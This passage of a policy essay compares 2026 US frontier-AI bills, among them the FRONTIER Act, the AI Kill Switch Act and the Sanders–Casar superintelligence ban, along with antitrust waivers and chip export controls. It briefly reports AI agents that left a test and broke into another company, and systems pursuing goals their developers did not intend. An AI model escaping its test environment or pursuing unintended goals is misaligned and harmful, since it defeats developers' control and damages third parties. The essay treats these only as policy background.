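The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into tiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents.

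A developer that also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer with revenues above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continually. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier.

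The same post explains why the lowest tier has no revenue test. Under an earlier draft, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained the most advanced models without any obligations to the government. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, whose new company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act closes the loophole for incident reports but not for the requirements of higher tiers. The second tier has both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still not need a framework or an audit.

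According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, regardless of wealth, to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including use of the model inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This power fits the technical-difficulty diagnosis because the model's risk can trigger it even if the developer has behaved well. But the Secretary would have to justify each order, whereas someone who expects even careful developers to fail would want them to prove safety before starting.

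Three other provisions suggest that the drafters thought the technical problem was manageable:

- The government could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. It would have to consider advances in efficiency, yet more efficient methods let developers build equally dangerous models with *less* computing power. In 2023 Yudkowsky asked for a limit that would fall over time, for exactly this reason.
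- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so a reckless military project would not count.
- Before licensing an outside assessor, officials would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate to keep models at an acceptable level of risk. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, it is hard to see what an adequate plan for assessing one would contain.

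On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also regulate an activity by requiring disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and at the end of November Trahan had not published the full text.

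### A switch for the biggest sellers

Of all these proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the widest gap between the danger it describes and the people it covers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote it to make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. Among other triggers, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system pursued "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", which is almost the definition of an alignment failure.

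Yet the bill covers only systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts academic and non-commercial use. On a strict reading, a company's newest and most capable model would be outside the law until the calendar year after it first earned that much. The department would have to update these definitions by rule every year, taking account of national security and the burden on small businesses, and could use those updates to narrow the gap.

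The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach at Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu could answer that the agents left the test when they broke into another company, but that would not make an unreleased model a commercial product. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it counts loss of control as a critical incident, with no exception for tests.

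In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, accuse the companies more harshly than any other sponsors do, but their bill would regulate far more than companies. The 3 September press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" and complains that the companies are "racing to develop more and more advanced AI without proper safety precautions". Under the bill, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy a superintelligence, so the ban would also apply to a cautious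 non-profit.

The two parts of the bill rest on different assumptions about the technical problem. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced development only until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process. The temporary pause makes sense only if rules can make that work safe enough. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

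The summary gives no threshold for computing power or revenue. Its main definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would include a small but very capable model, which a computing-power threshold could miss. But a developer might not know whether a training run was legal until it had finished, and people could argue that some existing systems already meet the definition.

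The words "person or entity" may not cover the government, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes it. If Sanders and Casar want to stop the armed forces from building a superintelligence, the bill should explicitly cover them.

In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed the ban among bills not yet formally introduced. Crowell & Moring wrote in a November guide that Sanders and Casar had introduced it in both houses in September. The guide also describes a related plan by Democratic Representative Ro Khanna to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists. Khanna would also punish individual employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, so his plan combines a rule about the technology with blame for particular people.

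A proposal by Pramila Jayapal, another House Democrat, focuses on companies instead. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve it. They could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. She seems as concerned about corporate power as about speed, though her proposal would also require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

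### Permission to slow down together

None of these measures would let companies agree with one another to slow down. The Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, bars rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products can look much like one to restrict supply and keep prices high.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society that forbade its members to compete on price argued that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The corporate-racing diagnosis uses the same reasoning. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety's sake could hardly count on a court to accept it, so a reliable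 exemption would have to come from Congress.

Congress has considered much narrower antitrust protection. In June, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have extended a 2015 law letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability (Roll Call, 2026). This would help companies warn one another about an attack by rogue agents, but it would not protect a promise to postpone the next model. The FRONTIER Act's official summary does not mention antitrust law.

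The case for a wider waiver depends on what companies would do with it. If, as Askell and colleagues believed, many of them would rather be careful together, a waiver could let them stop racing. If not, they could use it to divide the market or to agree on less safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. An AI waiver could guard against this by covering only specific commitments, such as a maximum size for training runs, and by requiring officials to attend the negotiations.

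The waiver might also have to last a long time. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may have no finishing line, only a continual effort to stay ahead. If so, companies that paused together for six months would face the same pressure when the pause ended. Someone who thinks the problem is mainly technical would add that, even with a waiver, an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and that those companies still need to discover how to control what they are building.

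### Restricting chips

People who see AI as a race between countries have their own bills, which had better prospects in late 2026. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers wanted to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. These controls would mostly bind American companies, though their aim is to hold back China.

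Export controls can also serve the technical-difficulty diagnosis if nationality does not determine who gets the chips. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative, proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. Their bill, as quoted in *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect humanity from AI's "existential risks". The restriction would apply even to American allies without such laws. China could get chips by passing them, whereas doing so would not affect its access under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

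### Two laboratories

An invented case shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A Californian company with 60 employees and no income trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million. It has spent $400 million on AI over three years. It takes every precaution its staff know of, tests the model for a year, and then offers it free to the public in America and Europe.

Another Californian company earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI over the same three years. It trains an equally capable model with the same amount of computing power. Because a rival is about to launch, it cuts its safety tests from six months to two weeks, then sells the model on both continents.

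| Measure | Small, careful laboratory | Large, careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53 (in force) | Basic disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The same, plus a published safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act (pending, as introduced) | Basic disclosure, incident reports, emergency orders | The same, plus a framework, annual audits and a licensed assessor |
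| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Nothing | Shutdown duties, once the system has earned $500 million in a calendar year |
| Sanders–Casar ban (pending) | Ban or pause, if the model is capable enough | Ban or pause, if the model is capable enough |
| Antitrust waiver (hypothetical) | Protection if it joins an agreement | Protection if it joins an agreement |

Someone who blames technical difficulty would say that SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act go wrong in the left-hand column, by treating small laboratories leniently. Suppose a small laboratory takes every known precaution and a large one takes half of them. If even a fully careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of failure (the *d* of the extended race model), the small laboratory's risk is 0.9 and the large one's is 0.95, so a law that is lenient with the small one leaves an almost equal danger less regulated. If careful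 developers fail only 10 per cent of the time, the risks are 0.1 and 0.55, and concentrating on the large laboratory makes much more sense.

Someone who blames corporate racing would object to treating the small, careful laboratory and the large, careless one alike, as the EU and SB 1047 do. If complying cost each of them $10 million a year, that would be about 7.5 per cent of the small laboratory's annual spending on AI and 0.1 per cent of the large one's. The law might push out the careful developer and leave the careless one. Someone worried about the national race would object to slowing either company while Chinese laboratories carried on, and perhaps also to letting the small one give its model away to anyone in the world.

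But the revenue tests single out the careless laboratory only because it is rich. If the small company had skipped its tests to catch up and the large one had taken its time, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would still put most of their duties on the large one. A law that closely followed the corporate-racing diagnosis would apply based on conduct, specifically whether a developer had left out precautions it knew how to take. SB 53's whistleblower protection is closer to this than its revenue threshold is, since an employee of either company could report the missing tests.
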